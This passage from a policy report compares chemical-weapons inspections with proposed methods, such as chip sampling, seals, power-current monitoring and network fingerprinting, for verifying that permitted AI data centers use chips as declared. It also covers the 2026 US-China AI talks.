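Supporters of the inspection system can attribute the lack of detections to deterrence. A government that wanted to make weapons would be foolish to do so at a plant that foreign inspectors may visit on five days' notice. Eight states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons to the OPCW, which has verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles. Few hidden programs have come to light among the 193 members in almost thirty years.

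Inspections only partly explain this. Many governments have no use for chemical weapons, which are unpopular and often less effective than conventional ones. Those governments would comply even without inspections.

Critics answer that the OPCW sees little because it visits the places that governments choose to declare. A challenge inspection could reach a hidden site, but no state is known to have requested one. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the Director-General reminded members that the staff "cannot initiate any investigation", even when there are credible allegations of chemical weapons use.

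Syria and Libya are strong evidence for the critics. Of the states that declared chemical weapons, only these two later had their governments overthrown, which gave outsiders a chance to search, and both had held weapons back. Two cases do not show that every declaring state did the same, especially since both governments were dictatorships that had given up their weapons under heavy foreign pressure. But both would have looked fully disarmed to anyone who checked only the declared stocks.

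Both explanations can be true, because inspections may keep weapons work out of declared plants by driving it to secret ones. In that case, a clean record at the declared plants would be accurate but weak evidence that the country is complying. A chip permit has the same limitation, because it covers declared sites such as licensed data centers but not a warehouse of smuggled chips.

### Evidence that could settle the question

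The Syrian archives are the most promising source. If officials wrote that they had kept weapons work away from certain plants because the OPCW might visit, that would be direct evidence of deterrence. If they instead used a plant that inspectors had cleared, that would point to a problem with the quality of the inspections as well as the choice of sites. The OPCW now has tens of thousands of pages to search, although officials may not have written down their reasons.

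Staged tests would help measure how well inspectors detect violations. A few governments could let experts prepare a volunteer plant with false records, a disguised tank or a trace of a harmless substitute chemical, then send in a team that did not know whether anything was wrong. The 1,923 visits would be fairly strong evidence that declared plants are clean if teams found the planted evidence nine times out of ten, but much weaker evidence if they found it one time in ten. More frequent sampling at randomly chosen plants would be a cheaper but less complete test.

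Inspections dropped during the pandemic. If plant managers follow the rules only when they expect a visit, inspectors should have found more problems afterwards. In 2024, they found issues requiring further attention on 6 percent of visits, close to the average of 7 percent for 2015 to 2018. This is slight evidence that standards did not slip. But those issues mostly concern ordinary compliance, and a manager who used the years with fewer inspections for weapons work could have cleaned up before the inspectors returned.

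Of these tests, only the archives would reveal much about undeclared sites. The best evidence about those sites would come from a few challenge inspections based on good intelligence. If inspectors arrived quickly, got full access and repeatedly found nothing, the fear of hidden plants would begin to look exaggerated. A single confirmed discovery would be stronger evidence, in the critics' favor, and would also show that the OPCW can find a secret site without waiting for a government to fall.

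## How inspectors could check a permitted AI data center

Since 2025, researchers have published several designs for checking what happens inside AI data centers, and in 2026 a few tested parts of these designs on real chips. Most of the designs are meant for a future treaty in which rivals check each other. A supplier that grants a permit could use many of the same methods, as long as the host state lets inspectors in.

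The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed an early inspection scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and developers would keep enough records to show inspectors how they had produced it. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues expanded the idea into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to catch violations on its own, so that the system still works if one fails. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

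Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated different kinds of agreement by how well governments could verify them. They think governments could already verify agreements to share AI chips, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They think governments can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. A permit like the one for H200s includes both an agreement to share chips and rules on what the chips compute.

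### Declaring the chips

Inspectors first need a list of the chips they should find. A useful list would give each chip's serial number, owner, arrival date and position in the racks. The list alone isn't proof, but inspectors can check it against the chips on site and the manufacturer's shipping records.

The list could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Declarations about how an operator uses its chips are more sensitive, because in Baker and colleagues' design they include training data, code and model weights.

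An operator can commit to such records without handing them over. A program turns the records into a short string called a hash. Changing a single digit would change the hash, and nobody can work backward from a well-made hash to the records. The operator gives inspectors the hash and keeps the records. If the inspectors later ask about a particular week, the operator must produce records that match the hash, so it cannot rewrite them after learning what the inspectors want to see.

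Declaring chips requires no new technology, and hashes are routine in computer security. The operator can still lie when it first writes the records.

### How many chips to check

Suppose that a data center in China declares 10,000 chips, in 1,250 servers of eight. If a fraction *f* of the chips are missing and an inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

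If 5 percent of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If 1 percent are missing, the inspector has to check about 299 for the same chance. These numbers would be almost the same at a site ten times as large, so sampling saves the most work at big sites. However, a clean sample of 59 also leaves room for more missing chips at a big site. At a site with 100,000 chips, nearly 5,000 could be missing and the inspector would still have a 5 percent chance of finding none missing.

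The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the chips, that each chip is picked independently, that the host cannot fill a gap once it knows the choice, and that a fake or borrowed chip never passes as the real one. To save time, an inspector might open eight servers and read all 64 chips. But if the operator has removed whole servers, those 64 chips amount to only eight independent checks, and the chance of finding a gap falls to about 34 percent. It would be better to pick 59 servers at random and check at least one chip in each.

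A missing chip may have broken or been sent for repair rather than diverted. The operator should therefore have to log each removal and keep the paperwork, or the faulty chip itself, for the next inspection.

Checking each chip's secret key would be more reliable than reading its sticker. But Baker and colleagues are wary of the security features in current AI chips, partly because lone researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' protections. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module.

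Inspectors who walk through the hall also see how the operator arranges and connects its machines, which a competitor might want to copy. The host could use managed access and escort the inspectors throughout, as hosts do in nuclear arms control. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but describes it as labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The survey rates the most demanding audits, which include taking sample chips apart, as not yet feasible.

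### How often to come

A good sample is useless if the inspector comes at the wrong time. Suppose that visits come at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that a diversion lasts *T* years. The chance that at least one visit falls within that period is

1 − *e*^(−*rT*).

If inspectors visit a site once every five years on average, there is about an 18 percent chance that they visit during a one-year diversion. If each visit has a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion, the overall chance of detection is about 17 percent. Checking 299 chips per visit instead of 59 would raise this by only about one percentage point, so a government with few inspectors should generally use them to make more visits rather than to check more chips on each visit.

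| Average frequency of visits | Chance of a visit during a one-month diversion | Chance of a visit during a one-year diversion |
|---|---|---|
| One every five years | 2% | 18% |
| One a year | 8% | 63% |
| Three a year | 22% | 95% |
| Twelve a year | 63% | Over 99.9% |

The figures apply only if the operator gets no warning and cannot predict the next visit from the last one. BIS end-use checks in China do come with warning.

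Inspectors can more easily detect chips that are removed permanently, because those chips will still be missing at the next visit, whenever it comes. But with one visit every five years, the average wait would be five years, and by then the chips would have done most of their useful work.

Inspectors may be able to visit each licensed site three times a year if there are few of them. If ten licensed companies had five sites each, inspectors would make 150 visits a year. That is nearly as many checks as BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024, so BIS would need more staff or have to give up most of its other checks there.

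### Sealing the racks

Seals would help inspectors detect tampering between visits. An inspector closes a rack or server with a seal that nobody can open and replace without leaving a mark. If the operator takes out chips for six months and puts them back before the next visit, counting the chips won't reveal their removal, but the broken seal will show that someone opened the rack. Inspectors would need to examine a random sample of seals on each visit and replace some of them, in case the operator has learned to copy them.

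Cameras can help explain a broken seal. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras that inspectors check on site, like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The footage could reveal the hall's layout and its security guards' routines, so it should stay in the building, where the host and the inspectors could watch the relevant minutes together.

Data centers already use security cameras, and ordinary seals are cheap. Server enclosures that can resist tampering by a skilled government laboratory are much less mature, and Baker and colleagues list them as needing more research. Technicians have to open servers to replace faulty parts. If a site with 10,000 chips needed ten repairs a week, an inspector could not attend each one, so the operator would have to do some of them on camera and apply a new numbered seal afterward.

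Seals prove that the hardware has stayed in place, but a forbidden customer can use a sealed server over the network as easily as an unsealed one.

### Confirming the customers

Customers get little attention in most of the new designs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only two require computing providers to know their customers. That omission makes some sense in a treaty that limits dangerous AI work no matter who does it, but American permits often allow a job for one customer and forbid the same job for another.

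Inspectors can sample servers and past records, as at any foreign data center, to find out who pays for the chips. This doesn't always show who benefits from them, and it exposes the operator's customer list. An independent auditor could instead examine the full list on site and report only whether it contained a forbidden customer. The government would have to trust the auditor, but it could check the auditor's work by sending a second auditor to repeat some of it.

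Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether a customer's declared work makes sense. For example, a large AI company that said it had used $1 billion worth of computing on weather forecasts would deserve further questions.

Employees may know more than the records show. The published credits for three well-known AI models name between 287 and 1,254 contributors each, so a large secret project would probably have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between staff and inspectors, and rewards for people who report violations. Such programs could start soon, but they would be weakest where inspectors need them most. A Chinese engineer who told American officials about military work would risk prison, and a government could give such work to a small team that it watched closely. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

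### Listening to the electricity supply

Chips draw current in different patterns when they train a model, run one for users or sit idle. An inspector can measure the current from outside the chip, without trusting its software. These measurements can show whether the chip is doing the kind of work its operator declared.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 could reveal undeclared work. A probe clamped to the chip's power supply recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson taught a program what normal current looked like using only the permitted work, which was answering prompts and idling, and the program then had to flag anything else. This is harder to evade than a program that looks for known signs of AI training, because a cheat has to imitate the declared work closely.

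Kimpson hid training in five ways, including alternating it with permitted work, running both at the same time and limiting the chip's power. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training. When it ran continuously, it caught all 188 complete episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

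Programs that learn from examples of training have done worse against unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's (2026) program, which used measurements of current, was 97 percent accurate on kinds of model it had not seen, but detected one disguised form of training only 48 to 88 percent of the time. A second test, which looked for each update to the model, raised that detection rate to at least 98 percent. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98 percent across nine types of chip, but only 43 percent against one disguise.

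Kimpson's results are impressive, but they come from a single chip running a small model, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector. At a site with 10,000 chips, one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour. That rate is unreliable because it is based on a single false alarm, but inspectors clearly could not investigate every alarm at anything close to 1,100 an hour. They could instead look for alarms on many chips at once, since training a large model usually uses many chips together, but they would then be more likely to miss small jobs.

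The recording of normal work is the weakest point. Kimpson used 340 five-second periods, about 28 minutes, to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 periods of training (a minute and a half) to that recording made the program miss training that ran alongside permitted work with no limit on its speed. The program raised no extra alarms and still caught undisguised training almost every time, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore need to control the chip completely while making the recording, and also test the program with disguised training.

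The measurements could also reveal when a company was training a new model, and a dishonest inspector might hide a transmitter in the sensor. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve a simple, open design, keep the sensors off the internet and take apart a random sample of them. A sensor could send only its alarms and leave the detailed readings on site. Very precise monitoring might require a sensor for every chip, while one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

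More importantly for American permits, current cannot show whether a model will recommend films or guide missiles.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Network traffic can provide a fuller record. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the inspectors' devices sit on every cable between the data center and the outside world. The devices hash all the traffic and pass only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator stores the original data. Inspectors can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one.

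The difficult part is stopping both sides from cheating through the device. An operator could hide a message in the timing of its data or in unused parts of the address labels, so the device changes both before the data leaves. An inspector might smuggle out more than hashes, so the cable to the inspectors runs through a simple optical splitter, which gives the operator an exact copy of everything the inspectors receive.

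The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the building over the network. It would not stop the work itself, and someone could still carry out a disk or connect an undeclared cable, so the method depends on guards, cameras and physical searches. Taps on the cables between chips could show more of the work, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require redesigning hardware right next to the chips.

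Nobody has built the device that Cankaya and colleagues describe. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months, which seems a small effort to find out whether the idea works.

### Running the work again

Inspectors could check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. In Baker and colleagues' version, the operator declares the code, data and saved stages of a training run. Inspectors choose a few short segments at random and run them again on chips they trust. If a rerun from the declared model ends close to the declared result, the operator probably did that part of the work as stated.

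The match has to be approximate, because large AI calculations can give slightly different results each time they are run. This makes some forgery possible, and researchers have found ways to fake a training record that passes simple tests. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend further tests of the code and data.

The operator has to submit its model weights and training data, the secrets it would least like a rival to see. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides build, guard and inspect together. The operator's data would enter encrypted, and an agreed program would check it. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave, so neither side could read the other's files.

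Choosing hardware that both sides trust would be difficult. The obvious way to repeat work from an H200 is to use another H200, but Beijing suspects Nvidia's chips of containing backdoors, and Washington would have similar doubts about Chinese chips. Inspectors could convert some of the code to run on another company's chips and check whether the results agree. This would be slower, but a false result caused by a hidden fault in one company's chips would be unlikely to appear on another's.

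Repeating work cannot by itself show that a data center did nothing else. Inspectors also need to compare the total work declared with the total time the chips were busy. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours available. Suppose sensors show the chips were busy for 7 million of these, and the declared jobs account for 6.4 million. The missing 600,000 chip-hours equal about 830 chips working all month, which on H200s is slightly above the capacity that would trigger a license under the remote access rule. But if the sensors or the estimates of declared work could be wrong by 10 percent, the gap might not exist. The method is therefore much better at exposing a large secret project than at exposing a customer who rents a small part of a big site.

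This system does not exist yet, and Harack and colleagues say it would take a few years to build even with serious effort. A simple version might be possible sooner for one licensed data center with a predictable workload, because inspectors would have fewer types of job to repeat.

### Forbidden work and undeclared sites

Even a perfect count of chips can miss two kinds of violation. The first is forbidden work done on a chip that is in the right rack with its seal intact. The second is work that is forbidden only because of its purpose. Inspectors could repeat a simulation and confirm exactly what the chip calculated, but the same simulation may serve a civilian or a military aircraft. An interview or a contract may be more useful than a sensor for determining the purpose.

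The other gap is undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the hardest problem as dangerous AI work needs fewer chips. Using Epoch AI's estimates, they count about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but only about three million, or 15 percent of the total, to specific buildings. The researchers focused on large sites, so a government with more money and spies could find many others. Still, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

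Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 chips of the generation before the H200, partly because large sites need distinctive cooling equipment. But a site with 1,000 chips could fit in an ordinary office building. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared allow challenge inspections, but inspectors first need a reason to suspect a particular building. A supplier's permit would rarely give them the right to enter a building the buyer had not named.

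Baker and colleagues argue that a system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will normally choose the easiest route. If nobody can find a hidden site, better seals at the declared sites may just push the forbidden work there. The seals would still have some value, because the cheat would have to find chips, power and staff outside the permit.

### Who would inspect

BIS could start inspections soonest if the permit is American. It knows the license conditions, can use American intelligence and can stop future sales. But a Chinese host has more reason to fear spying from BIS than from almost any other inspector.

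Nvidia would have the same conflict of interest as in the Megaspeed case, so it would be more useful as a source of shipping records and technical help than as the only inspector.

China would find it easier to agree to inspections by a neutral body. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the IAEA's methods could work for AI. Baker and colleagues point out that a new body would take time to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence agencies, though governments could pass it information. As a compromise, they mention that a national inspection office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct the interviews.

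An AI auditor could also read some of an operator's private records, report a short conclusion and then have its memory erased, which is impossible with a human inspector. Both governments would first have to trust the auditor, and each would suspect a model from the other's companies.

The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons directly. Direct inspection gives each side inspectors it trusts, and each can retaliate if the other obstructs them. Joint teams, or a neutral team with an observer from each country, would probably suit data centers better, because one side's specialists could watch for violations while the host's specialists watched for spying.

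The best choice for the current H200 licenses is probably a neutral company that both governments approve. It would work from BIS's list and report the same findings to both governments. Being paid would still give the company a conflict of interest, but the governments could reduce it by sharing the bill and choosing the sites themselves.

### What reciprocity would mean for American data centers

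The current permits give China no right to inspect American data centers. But if the two countries agreed to limit their AI work, China would be unlikely to accept inspections only on its own soil.

Reciprocal inspections would be uncomfortable for the United States. Its data centers hold many of the world's most valuable AI models. Private companies own most of these data centers, so the government might need their consent or a court warrant to let inspectors in. Some of the sites also do work for the military and the intelligence agencies. Chinese inspectors who learned about a security weakness at one of them could do far more damage than a rival who learned the formula for a pesticide.

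Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced weapons, so that governments can admit inspectors later. This would be cheap to do in a planned data center but very expensive in an existing one. They also suggest researching data centers built into shipping containers, which inspectors could check before an army moved them to a secret location. Sensors would then have to show that nobody had altered the contents.

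Reciprocity might also improve the rules. American officials who expected Chinese inspectors at American sites would have a strong reason to limit what inspectors could copy, and Chinese companies would benefit from the same limits. But both sides might restrict inspectors so tightly that they learned almost nothing. A trial at one volunteer data center in each country, with ordinary commercial work and no secret models, would help show how strict the limits could be while still allowing useful inspections.

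### The talks of September and November 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI, but news reports of their talks do not mention inspections or any other way to verify how data centers use chips. Officials may have raised the subject in private.

China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that when the two leaders met in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

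Before the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the talks closest to verification, because inspectors who examine a model need tests that both sides accept. But sharing test methods does not give either country the right to use them in the other. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the public still did not know who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

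After the summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen pointed out that neither side had explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement would also be one of the hardest to check. Harack and colleagues think governments could verify rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent, even after five years of preparation.

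Optimists think better technology could make an agreement easier. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could let governments and companies prove they are following rules without revealing secrets. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that such tools could let both countries slow AI development without relying on trust alone. Amodo has an interest in the idea because it works on this technology, and it hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment. Still, the experiment shows that at least one of the tools can work in a laboratory.

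Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University is more skeptical. He wrote in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) that the September summit had made little progress on AI and that binding rules for both countries were "currently off the table". He thinks China suspects that the United States talks about safety to keep China in second place, and that neither government wants to slow down. He also doubts that the incident channel will help much, because China has difficulty sharing information in a crisis.

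Bresnick's view fits the events of November better. Bessent described only one new AI commitment, the one on military decisions, and the United States tightened its controls on Chinese access to chips the same week. The optimists are right that the tools need years of work before any agreement could rely on them, which is a good reason to begin testing them now. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
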